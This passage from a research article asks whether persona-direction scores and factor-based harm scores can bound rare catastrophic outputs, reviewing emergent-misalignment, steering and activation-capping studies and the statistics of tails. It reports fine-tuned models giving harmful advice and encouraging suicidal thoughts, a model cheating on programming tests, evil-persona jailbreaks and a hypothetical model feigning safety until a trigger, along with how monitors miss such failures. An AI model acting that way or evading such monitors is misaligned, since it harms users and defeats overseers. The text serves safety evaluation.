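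| A low score rules harm out | Look for harmful answers among those with low scores |

The developer's argument needs low scores to rule harm out. Most experiments test one of the other two claims.

### Steering as a test of causation

A correlation between score and harm could come from something else that affects both. To test for causation, researchers steer the model: while it writes, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations,

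$$h \leftarrow h + \beta \hat v.$$

A positive $\beta$ pushes the model towards the persona and a negative one pushes it away. If harm rises with $\beta$, and a random vector of the same size has no effect, the direction influences behaviour. Pushing too hard makes the text incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited incoherent answers to 10%. Steering can also help estimate how often rare outputs occur, by making them common enough to count.

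Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. It did so in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

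Wang and colleagues explain this by personas. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and some of them are more likely to give bad advice than others. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who tend to give it, so the model also takes on their other habits.

To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model misbehave on a test of 44 other prompts. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona produced misbehaviour without any bad training data, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. These steering results are good evidence that raising the score causes harm.

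Nadaf tested the same claim on Qwen2.5-14B. Injecting the persona subspace into the untouched model caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned, while a random vector of equal size made no difference. Fine-tuning left 27.7% of answers misaligned, but the rate was 0.0% when Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout the run. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no such effect.

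The removal experiment suggests that this kind of harm cannot develop without the persona subspace, which is relevant to whether low scores rule harm out. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked learning from those examples altogether. The measurement is also coarse. If none of 2,100 answers were misaligned (the number of answers behind the 27.7% figure), the rate would be below about one in 700 with 95% confidence, a bound 1,400 times Model A's target. This bound assumes independent answers, but many were repeated answers to the same questions.

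In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes a latent control variable, "character", which then governs behaviour across tasks. They generated answers to the same questions about health, careers and cars in three characters: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. They then fine-tuned two small open models on these answers and, for comparison, fine-tuned others on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice.

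Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment than training on the incorrect advice, which produced almost none. Models trained on the evil answers kept their scores on a general knowledge test, while those trained on the incorrect advice scored lower. Lost competence therefore does not explain the misbehaviour. All three characters appeared in subject areas outside the training data, although evil appeared less strongly there than the other two.

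These results show that a disposition can spread from narrow data, but they do not isolate the internal variable behind it. Su and colleagues changed the training answers, and the evil answers were openly malicious as well as in character. They report that several kinds of failure have overlapping internal representations, and they explicitly do not claim that character is the only latent variable behind misalignment. The incorrect advice had almost no effect here, which is odd because the same data made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Differences in the models or the judges could explain this.

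### One harmful persona or several

If a single internal variable controls many harms, one score could stand in for all of them. Several findings point this way. Nadaf's persona subspaces for four unrelated subject areas overlap at 0.513, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. They existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also found that training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, which looks like a switch between characters. (*An Emergent Mirage*, a 2026 replication, casts some doubt on such quick recoveries: in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), they came largely from differences in the length of the training answers.)

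In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) compared 15 versions of GPT-4.1 before harmful fine-tuning, after it, and after corrective training. Models that gave more harmful answers also expressed worse intentions (a rank correlation of 0.90) and described themselves as worse (0.79). The researchers conclude that these measures reflect a shared underlying state.

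After corrective training, the average scores of the models that had first learned incorrect trivia fell to 0.09 for harmful intentions and 0.14 for self-description, on scales from 0 to 1. Their answers still averaged 0.43 for harm, compared with 0.07 for the untouched models. Most of that gap came from the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found an even sharper split. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, yet over ten tries per test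 question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions respectively. In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-description in every model.

Wang and colleagues' own results are also evidence against using a single variable. Six of the ten directions they kept concern sarcasm or related styles, and different directions cause different kinds of harm. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering towards satire could cause errors. The fine-tuned models also had different profiles of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's profile matched that of any one direction.

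Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) confirm this more widely in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

Another test is whether a direction from one misaligned model works in another. Earlier studies found that directions from different datasets were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this similarity depends on the format of the data.

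| Training data behind the two directions | Model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

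The low values might arise because the directions include the difference between code and conversation. But Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also finds that directions are domain-specific, with no single "evilness" vector across its datasets.

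As an alternative to the persona explanation, Li and colleagues propose that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation averaged −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona. But the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66, about as strong as with fine-tuning (−0.65).

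The evidence is consistent with different harms partly sharing a structure, though large parts are specific to each kind of data. Nadaf's overlap of 0.513 is far above chance, but nearly half of each subspace lies outside the others. Model A's developer could therefore learn little about harmful behaviour in coding tasks from a low score on a direction built from bad medical advice.

### Average scores and average harm

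Within the fine-tuning domains that Wang and colleagues studied, the rise in toxic-persona activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. The toxic-persona direction was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Measured misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but the direction was more active and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

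Nghiem and colleagues built an "evil" vector in the style of Chen and colleagues and tested it as an alarm during fine-tuning. They saved 468 checkpoints from four small models and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. A monitor that combined seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction, missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

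A single score could not distinguish two fine-tuned Llama models that had moved equally far along the main axis of change, although one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Nghiem and colleagues could tell them apart only by using all seven directions. Their monitor measures change from a starting model, and it failed when that model was already misaligned. If Model A acquired a rare harmful tendency in its original training, a comparison with its own starting point could miss it.

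These experiments compare whole models, while Lu and colleagues tracked changes within a model over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the model near its default character. Conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved it steadily away, which the researchers call persona drift. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's score. Everyday traffic includes the kinds of conversations that produced drift, so Model A's scores on recipes and spreadsheets would not represent all of its use.

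Drift increases the risk of harmful answers but doesn't determine whether they occur. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role and an unrelated question, scored its answer on the Assistant axis, and then asked a harmful question. They combined 2,750 such openings with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the first answer's score and the rate of harmful second answers had a magnitude of 0.39–0.52, which accounts for 15–27% of the variance. The model moved equally far from its default character when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

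The effects of small changes to a prompt are even harder to predict. Li and colleagues added random tokens to eight questions and measured how harm changed within each fine-tuned model. The rank correlation between persona score and harm was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third. For paraphrases it was 0.15–0.24. They grouped similar scores before computing the correlations, which usually makes a relationship look stronger. A direction they fitted specifically to predict harm did better, at 0.33–0.75, so noisy grading does not fully explain the persona score's low correlations.

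Researchers can also apply persona directions to training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) finds that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. It compares two collections of text that teach a model the same false facts. One came from an instruction to assert the facts, and the other presents them as part of the world. Of eight persona directions, only sycophancy reliably separated the two collections, and it may have detected the instruction itself. For three of the facts, the text from the instruction scored lower on the "evil" direction.

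### Harmful answers with low scores

To test whether a low score rules out harm, researchers have to look for harmful answers where the score looks safe. Lu and colleagues found that when a model's opening answer scored near the Assistant end of the axis, the model very rarely gave a harmful answer to the harmful question that followed. This is the most encouraging evidence for Model A's developer, but it doesn't show how the harmful answers themselves would have scored.

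Lu and colleagues also forced the score to stay in a normal range, a method they call activation capping. Whenever an activation's projection on the Assistant axis $v$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the method raises it to $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0\big).$$

With a threshold of 5, a projection of 3 becomes 5 and a projection of 6 stays the same. The researchers set the threshold near the average projection for the model's default character and applied it at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, and performance on four capability tests did not drop.

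The other 40% or so of the harmful answers remained, even though the score at the capped layers was at least as good as a typical default answer's. These jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time without capping, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts still produced harmful answers with it. A score corrected by capping may be weaker evidence of safety than one that was good without it, because other parts of the activations can still encode the harmful persona. But even without a jailbreak, when the models were presumably close to their default character, they gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of the harmful questions.

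Wang and colleagues also found a natural exception. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code, mathematics and other answers written by people, and some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers although the toxic persona was barely active. Most of these answers were less malicious than those from models trained on synthetic bad advice. One answer told a user who was annoyed with a neighbour to urinate on the lawn every morning to assert dominance. The misalignment occurred alongside incoherent writing, and it fell below 1% when the researchers excluded models with more than 5% incoherent answers.

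Wang and colleagues call a rate below 1% negligible, which is reasonable for their purposes, but such a rate could still be thousands of times Model A's target. An incoherent model can also endorse mass killing without having a stable villainous persona, and a persona score would be the wrong tool for detecting that. The score would also miss a harmful persona that appears only after a trigger, as in some of Su and colleagues' models, if the developer's prompts never included the trigger.

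Model A's developer could have a judge read the 10,000 low-scoring answers. If none endorsed mass killing, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate among such answers is below about 3 in 10,000, a bound 300 times the target. The developer could have drawn the same conclusion from the same answers without scoring them.

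## Which assumptions turn a low score into a bound

Persona scores add information to a plain count of harmful answers only if the developer makes assumptions about how harm depends on the score and how the scores vary.

### Harm at low scores and the frequency of high scores

Let $S$ be the persona score of one answer, $c$ a cut-off, and $E$ the event that the answer endorses mass killing. Every endorsement scores either above the cut-off or not, so

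$$\Pr(E) = \Pr(E,\, S \le c) + \Pr(E,\, S > c) \;\le\; \Pr(E \mid S \le c) + \Pr(S > c).$$

The developer needs limits on how often low-scoring answers endorse mass killing and on how often answers score high. For the two limits to total one in a million, it could set each at one in two million.

Sampling alone gives far too weak a bound. Suppose the developer sets the cut-off at the highest of its 10,000 scores. With 95% confidence, fewer than 3 in 10,000 future answers will score above it. If none of the 10,000 sampled answers endorses mass killing, then with the same confidence, fewer than 3 in 10,000 future answers will do so. Adding the two limits gives 6 in 10,000, and the confidence falls to 90% because either limit could be wrong. Ignoring the scores gives a better result, since the second limit alone is 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

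The developer could block every answer that scores above the cut-off. If the filter runs as written, no high-scoring answer can get through, so all the remaining risk lies in low-scoring answers. Lu and colleagues' results with activation capping suggest that this risk can be considerable, at least when users try to jailbreak the model.

The inequality doesn't help with the harm factor from the safety tests, because Model A has one harm score, −2, for all its answers. For any cut-off above −2, the frequency of high scores is zero, and the inequality reduces to the probability that a model with a score of −2 endorses mass killing, which is what the developer wanted to know. A score for a whole model can give a bound only through a curve that converts scores into failure rates.

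### What a mean and a standard deviation guarantee

Suppose a judge grades the severity of each answer on a continuous scale, and an answer counts as catastrophic if its grade crosses a threshold. Model A's average grade is 5 standard deviations below the threshold, with the standard deviation measured across its own answers. The probability that one of its answers crosses the threshold depends on the shape of the distribution of its grades.

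| What the developer knows about the grades | Probability of crossing a threshold 5 standard deviations away | Distance needed for one in a million, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| They follow a normal distribution | 2.9 in ten million | 4.75 |
| They follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | 1.6 in a thousand | 60 |
| Their distribution has a single peak | At most 1 in 56 | 667 |
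| Only their mean and standard deviation | At most 1 in 26 | 1,000 |

The Student t distribution looks like a bell curve but produces more extreme values, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. The last row comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\Pr(X \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because one distribution reaches the limit exactly. For $k = 5$, 25 of every 26 answers in that distribution have a grade 0.2 standard deviations below the average, and the other is exactly at the threshold. A model that almost always behaves in one way but occasionally switches to a harmful character would produce grades with roughly this distribution.

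Test data can rule out some of these shapes. If the grades followed the Student t distribution in the table, about 16 of 10,000 answers would cross the threshold, so a sample with none is strong evidence against that distribution. But suppose the grades are normal except that one answer in 100,000 is catastrophic. A sample of 10,000 then has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic answers. If it contains none, a normal distribution would fit the sample well, although the true tail probability is 35 times what that distribution predicts.

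More detailed statistics give only limited help. If the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is the same as for a normal distribution ($3\sigma^4$), the probability of crossing the threshold is at most $3/5^4$, or 1 in 208. To guarantee a probability of at most one in a million, the threshold must then be 42 standard deviations from the mean instead of 1,000. However, this average depends on rare answers. If one answer in a million lay 50 standard deviations from the mean, it would add $6.25\sigma^4$ to the normal value of $3\sigma^4$, but a sample of 10,000 answers would have only about a 1% chance of containing such an answer.

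### A failure too rare to affect the correlations

Factor analysis starts from correlations, and a rare failure hardly changes them. Suppose Model A never endorses mass killing, and Model B is identical except on one everyday prompt in a million, where it always endorses it. On those prompts, Model B also flatters the user and invents sources, each by 10 standard deviations more than usual.

Suppose the two habits correlate at 0.72 across Model A's conversations. In Model B, the failures raise the covariance by 10 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.0001 and raise each variance by the same amount. The correlation becomes

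$$\frac{0.72 + 0.0001}{1 + 0.0001} \approx 0.72003.$$

With 10,000 conversations, the standard error of this correlation is about 0.005, more than 100 times the change. The sample also has a 99% chance of containing none of the failing prompts, in which case the two models would produce the same data.

Comparing averages across models doesn't help either. On a scale from 1 to 5, a failure on one prompt in a million can change a model's average grade by at most four millionths of a point. Loadings, eigenvalues and fit indices all depend on these averages, so they barely change. Model B would get almost the same harm score as Model A.

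ARC describes one way a failure could be confined to a few prompts. A model that is only pretending to be safe might wait for an input that signals a real opportunity, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve eventually. Testers who don't have the solution can't write that prompt. The cause could also be accidental, such as an odd combination of topic and language that training never covered.

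A low correlation also doesn't show that the factor is irrelevant. Suppose the factor is normally distributed and the model endorses mass killing whenever, and only when, the factor is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens once in a million answers. The correlation between the factor and the event is then only 0.005, so the factor accounts for 0.0025% of the event's variance even though it fully determines the event. The loading of such a rare yes-or-no event would also be close to zero if the factor had no effect on it.

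### A ceiling on safe answers

Item response theory seems better suited to rare failures because its S-shaped curve gives a failure rate at any level of latent safety. Take a question about mass killing with a slope (discrimination) of 2 and a difficulty of −5. Model A's latent safety is 2, so its distance from the question's difficulty is 7. The curve then predicts a failure rate of

$$1 - \sigma(2 \times 7) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{14}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-7},$$

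or 8.3 in ten million, just inside the developer's target.

This assumes that the probability of a safe answer approaches 1 as latent safety rises. A more general curve has a ceiling $d$:

$$P(\text{safe}) = d\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

In educational testing, the ceiling allows for careless slips by students who know the answer. A language model could slip by sampling an unlikely word or misreading an unusual prompt. With $d = 0.999$, Model A's failure rate is about one in a thousand, which is 1,200 times the original prediction, and raising its latent safety further would barely reduce that rate.

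The developer cannot tell the two curves apart with ordinary test data. If forty models whose latent safety follows a bell curve each answer the question once, the chance that all of them pass is 99% without the ceiling and 95% with it. If they all passed, the developer would remove the question.

Results from about 170 models confirm that ceilings are hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted increasingly flexible curves to the models' results on eight benchmarks and compared the curves using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises additional parameters. Adding a floor on the probability of a safe answer improved the criterion only on HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge sometimes passes harmful answers. Adding a ceiling as well never improved it. On several benchmarks, the curve with both limits fitted worse than the curve with only a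 floor. Since the first curve includes the second as a special case, the fitting procedure must have failed to find the best solution. The researchers attribute this to fitting up to about 5,000 parameters to about 170 patterns of answers. They reasonably chose the simpler curve for ranking models, but their results don't show that the ceiling is 1.

Repeated sampling from Model A could test one ceiling at a time. About 3,000 answers to the question without a failure would rule out a ceiling of 0.999 with 95% confidence. The developer's target requires a ceiling of at least 0.999999, which would take three million answers without a failure to show, as many as a plain test needs.

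Even without a ceiling, the predicted failure rate depends on the choice of curve. Some analysts use the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one. With matched slopes, the two never differ by more than about one percentage point, so they are almost interchangeable for ranking models. At Model A's distance from the question, however, the normal curve gives a failure rate of about one in $10^{16}$, billions of times lower than the logistic curve does.

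### Extremes that occur together

The factor model has a further gap, because two pairs of behaviours can have the same correlation but very different chances of being extreme together. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), describe linear correlation as a natural measure of dependence for normal and other elliptical distributions, but argue that risk managers need more than correlation.

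Statisticians separate the two issues with a copula, which describes how quantities vary together after each has been converted to a percentile. The coefficient of upper tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is equally extreme, in the limit of ever more extreme values:

$$\lambda_U = \lim_{q \to 1} \Pr(U_1 > q \mid U_2 > q),$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the percentiles, written as numbers from 0 to 1.

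Suppose flattery and scam assistance have a correlation of 0.5 across a model's answers. With a normal copula, an answer in the top 1% for scam assistance has a 13% chance of being in the top 1% for flattery. That chance falls to 5% at one in a thousand and about 0.4% at one in a million, and it approaches zero at rarer levels. With a Student t copula that has the same correlation and 3 degrees of freedom, the chance is 31% at one in a million and falls no further. At one in a million, which is the level that matters to the developer, the two chances differ by a factor of about 70.

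Measurements that share a factor may or may not become extreme together. Krupskii, Huser and Genton (2015) show in *Factor Copula Models for Replicated Spatial Data* that when each measurement is the sum of a common factor and its own normally distributed part, the tail of the common factor determines which happens. If the factor and the individual parts are all independent with a variance of 1, any two measurements have a correlation of 0.5. $\lambda_U$ is zero if the factor is normal, 0.48 if it is exponential, and 1 if its tail follows a power law. An analyst who sees only the correlations would estimate the same loadings in all three cases.

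The usual statistical software does not require the analyst to choose among these cases. *Factor copula models for non-Gaussian longitudinal data* (2024) points out that a factor copula model built entirely from normal distributions is equivalent to the item response model with a cumulative normal curve. An analyst who uses that curve therefore assumes that different behaviours have no tail dependence.

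For Model A, the most important link is between one extreme behaviour and the factor itself. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements*, study the corresponding problem in finance, where a stock's return is a multiple of the market's return plus a part specific to the stock. Their formula covers the case in which both parts follow Student t distributions:

| Which part has the heavier tail | Tail dependence between behaviour and factor |
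|---|---|
| The unique part | 0 |
| Neither (both have $\nu$ degrees of freedom) | $1 / \big(1 + (\sigma_u / \lambda_j)^{\nu}\big)$ |
| The factor | 1 |

Here $\lambda_j$ is the behaviour's loading and $\sigma_u$ the standard deviation of its unique part, with the factor's standard deviation set to 1. If the unique part has the heavier tail, the most extreme instances of the behaviour nearly all occur at unremarkable factor scores, and a low score offers little protection. If both tails are equally heavy with 3 degrees of freedom, a loading of 0.9 gives a tail dependence of 0.90, and a loading of 0.6 gives 0.30. At 0.232, the loading for sandbagging in Petrova and Burden's results, it is only 0.01. (Their loadings describe differences between models, so the developer would need to estimate loadings across answers separately.)

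For a normal factor, the tail dependence is zero, but this limit can be misleading for one-in-a-million answers. If the factor and the unique parts are all normal, the factor score averages about 4.5 among the top one in a million answers for a behaviour with a loading of 0.9. Fewer than one in 500 of these answers score below 3, so a cut-off at 3 would catch nearly all of them. With a loading of 0.232, the average is just over 1, and the same cut-off would catch about 3%.

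Malevergne and Sornette also conclude that tail dependence is zero for an exponential factor, because its tail falls faster than any power law. Krupskii and colleagues instead get 0.48, and a direct calculation supports them. A developer therefore can't assume that factors with fairly light tails never produce joint extremes.

Estimating tail dependence directly is close to impossible, because the number of observations shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* (Malevergne and Sornette, 2002) instead infers it from the ordinary range of the data, assuming that the factor model still holds in the tail. The paper tests its predictions against the ten largest market losses between 1962 and 2000, which it did not use for calibration. The predictions agreed well with how often individual stocks had large losses at the same time, except in the crash of October 1987,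 when stocks fell together more than the model predicted. This result supports extrapolating to moderately rare events, but the extrapolation failed for the most extreme one.

*Dimension Reduction in Multivariate Extremes via Latent Linear Factor Models* (2026) defines a factor model for tail dependence alone, with its own matrix of loadings. Model A's developer could use this factor model for behaviours that reach extremes in testing. For endorsements of mass killing, the developer would have no extreme cases from which to estimate the loadings.

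Ignoring a common factor can cause even larger errors than choosing the wrong tail. In ARC's illustration of how one might estimate an event too rare to sample, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $10^{-40}$. But suppose each feature is active when an underlying normal variable is in its top 1%, and a common factor gives these variables a pairwise correlation of 0.5. The probability is then about 1.4 in a million. If a rare persona switched all the features on together, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

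### Conditions that are sufficient

A low score supports a bound if three conditions hold. The probability of a catastrophic output must depend on the prompt only through the score, the developer must know how that probability rises with the score, and the distribution of scores must have a light tail.

If the probability of harm depends only on the score $s$, one curve $h(s)$ gives that probability for every kind of prompt. The developer can then measure the curve where harm is common, for example by steering the model toward the persona, and apply it to everyday answers. In the simplest case, harm is impossible at or below a cut-off, so the probability of harm is at most the frequency of scores above it.

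A Chernoff bound limits that frequency. It starts from Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity with average $m$ reaches a value $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. Rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and apply Markov's inequality to $e^{tS}$ for some positive $t$:

$$\Pr(S \ge k) = \Pr\big(e^{tS} \ge e^{tk}\big) \le e^{-tk}\,\mathrm{E}\big[e^{tS}\big].$$

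Now suppose the developer has proved that $\mathrm{E}[e^{tS}] \le e^{t^2/2}$ for every positive $t$. A normal distribution satisfies this exactly, and distributions with lighter tails can satisfy it too. The bound becomes $e^{t^2/2 - tk}$, which is smallest at $t = k$:

$$\Pr(S \ge k) \le e^{-k^2/2}.$$

At 5 standard deviations, this gives 3.7 in a million. To get below one in a million, the cut-off must be $\sqrt{2 \ln 10^6}$, or 5.26, standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's inequality required 1,000 standard deviations.

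In practice, harm probably becomes gradually more likely as the score rises. Suppose an average answer has a one in 100 million chance of endorsing mass killing, and this chance rises at most tenfold with each standard deviation, so that $h(s) \le 10^{s-8}$. The same assumption about the scores gives

$$\Pr(E) = \mathrm{E}[h(S)] \le 10^{-8}\,\mathrm{E}\big[e^{S \ln 10}\big] \le 10^{-8}\,e^{(\ln 10)^2/2} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-7}.$$

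Model A would easily meet its target. But variation in the score raises the limit to 14 times the risk of an average answer, so a developer who looked only at the average score would underestimate the risk.

The result is sensitive to the slope of the curve. In this example, the probability of harm reaches 1 in 10 at 7 standard deviations, which is common enough to measure by steering. If that probability fell only fivefold with each standard deviation below that point, the tail probability for normally distributed scores would be about 4.7 in a million, which is too high to meet the target.

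To support the first condition, the developer can compare answers with the same score and check whether anything else, such as the subject or the role the model is playing, predicts harm. Lu and colleagues' comparison of angels and demons is discouraging, because the role made a difference even at the same distance from the default character. Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace is more encouraging, but the experiment was too small to detect rates near Model A's target.

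The developer could test the curve by steering the model at several strengths, fitting the curve to the stronger settings, and checking whether it predicts the rate of harm at a weaker one. If harm falls more slowly than predicted, the curve is not safe to extrapolate. Even if the check succeeds, the failure rate could still level off at low scores, which is the ceiling problem again. If one answer in 100,000 were harmful regardless of the score, this would barely change the rates measured under strong steering, but it would put Model A at ten times its target.

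A light tail is hard to establish from a sample. If scores follow a standard normal distribution and $t = 5$, nearly nine-tenths of $\mathrm{E}[e^{tS}]$ comes from scores above 3.8, which occur in fewer than one answer in 10,000. An average of $e^{tS}$ over 10,000 answers will therefore usually be too low, and the bound computed from it will be too optimistic. Activations can also have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a proof for one distribution of prompts may not hold for another.

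The developer might try to prove the condition from the structure of the score. Suppose the score is an average over 1,000 tokens, each with a value between 0 and 1. If the values were independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a version of the Chernoff bound for averages, would limit the probability that the score exceeds its mean by 0.1 to $e^{-2 \times 1000 \times 0.1^2}$, or about 2 in a billion. But a switch to a harmful character raises the values of many tokens at once. If the values moved together within ten independent blocks of 100 tokens, the limit would be 82%, which is too weak to be useful.

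If the developer blocks high-scoring answers, it doesn't need to assume a light tail, because no released answer has a high score. It would still need to bound the rate of harm among the answers it releases. Without a reliable curve, that would take about three million released answers, none of which endorses mass killing.

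## Testing whether low scores go with rare failures

The assumptions behind a bound are hard to check within a single model. The developer could instead check across many models whether those with low harm scores produce fewer extreme outputs. If the relationship were close enough, it could support a claim about Model A even if nobody knew why it held.

### Designing the test

The tester needs a pool of models or saved checkpoints and a harm score for each, based on ordinary safety tests. The score must exclude questions about mass killing, because otherwise the test would partly predict the event from itself. The tester fixes the scores first, so that no one can adjust them to fit the results, and then estimates each model's tail probability separately, using the same prompts, judge and temperature for all.

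Tail probabilities can differ by factors of thousands, so it makes sense to compare them on a logarithmic scale. The simplest prediction is a straight line,

$$\log_{10} p_m = \alpha + \beta F_m + \varepsilon_m,$$

where $p_m$ is model $m$'s tail probability, $F_m$ its harm score, and $\varepsilon_m$ the prediction error in orders of magnitude. An error of 2 means that the model fails 100 times as often as the line predicts.

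A rank correlation between $F_m$ and $p_m$ measures whether models with lower scores tend to fail less often. It would stay the same if every tail probability were a thousand times higher. It can also be high when the model with the lowest harm score has the highest tail probability, which is the case that matters most. With 40 models, the rank correlation would still be 0.85 in that case if the scores put the other 39 in exactly the right order.

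The tester should therefore also report how widely the errors scatter. Suppose the line predicts a tail probability of one in ten million for Model A, and the target is at most one in a million. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, Model A has about a 2% chance of missing the target. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the chance is 16%.

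The worst underprediction in the pool can give a confidence bound without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. The tester fits the line to one group of models and computes the errors for 19 others. If Model A is like a random draw from the same population, the chance that its error exceeds all 19 is 1 in 20. If the worst of the 19 failed 100 times as often as predicted, the developer could say with 95% confidence that Model A fails at most 100 times as often as predicted. A prediction below one in 100 million would then meet the target.

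However, Model A is probably not like a randomly drawn model. It is newer than the others, and its developer may have trained it on material similar to the tests behind the score. In addition, the 95% is the method's success rate across all models, but Model A is at the low end of the scale, where there are few models to compare it with and the errors may be larger.

Treating checkpoints from the same model as independent overstates the sample size. Nghiem and colleagues' 468 checkpoints came from only four models, so a peculiarity of one model could appear in a hundred data points. Holding out whole model families would guard against this. Small pools also give imprecise estimates. With 24 models, as in Petrova and Burden's study, an observed rank correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.81.

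Measuring the tail probabilities takes the most computation. To see about ten failures at a rate of one in a million, the tester needs ten million answers from each model, or 400 million for a pool of forty. Importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed. Some models will still show no failures, and the tester should keep them in the analysis with an upper limit on their failure rate, since dropping them would remove the safest models.

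The judge can distort the comparison too. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) studied 1,250 prompts that annotators had written to cover four kinds of harm, with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. People graded every prompt and answer for each kind of harm, and GPT-5 then graded the same texts. GPT-5 found 92% of the harm in the prompts but only 48% of the harm in the answers, and 77% of its alarms about answers were false. Where people had found no harm, it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, a rate nearly 50,000 times Model A's target. A judge that looks only for endorsements of mass killing might do better, because the study counted even mild harm.

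Nearly half of the grading errors on answers involved educational or explanatory text. A model that explains why a massacre was wrong could therefore trigger more false alarms than one that refuses to discuss it, and look worse even if it is safer. People should check the flagged answers before computing a correlation.

The test needs both harmless and harmful prompts, weighted to match everyday traffic. In Hu and colleagues' results, 40 answers were more harmful than their prompts, and 32 of those prompts were harmless. A test with only dangerous-looking prompts would miss such cases. But 29 of those 32 answers received the mildest harmful grade and none the most severe, while all seven of the most severe answers in the collection followed harmful prompts.

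### Repeated sampling from five models

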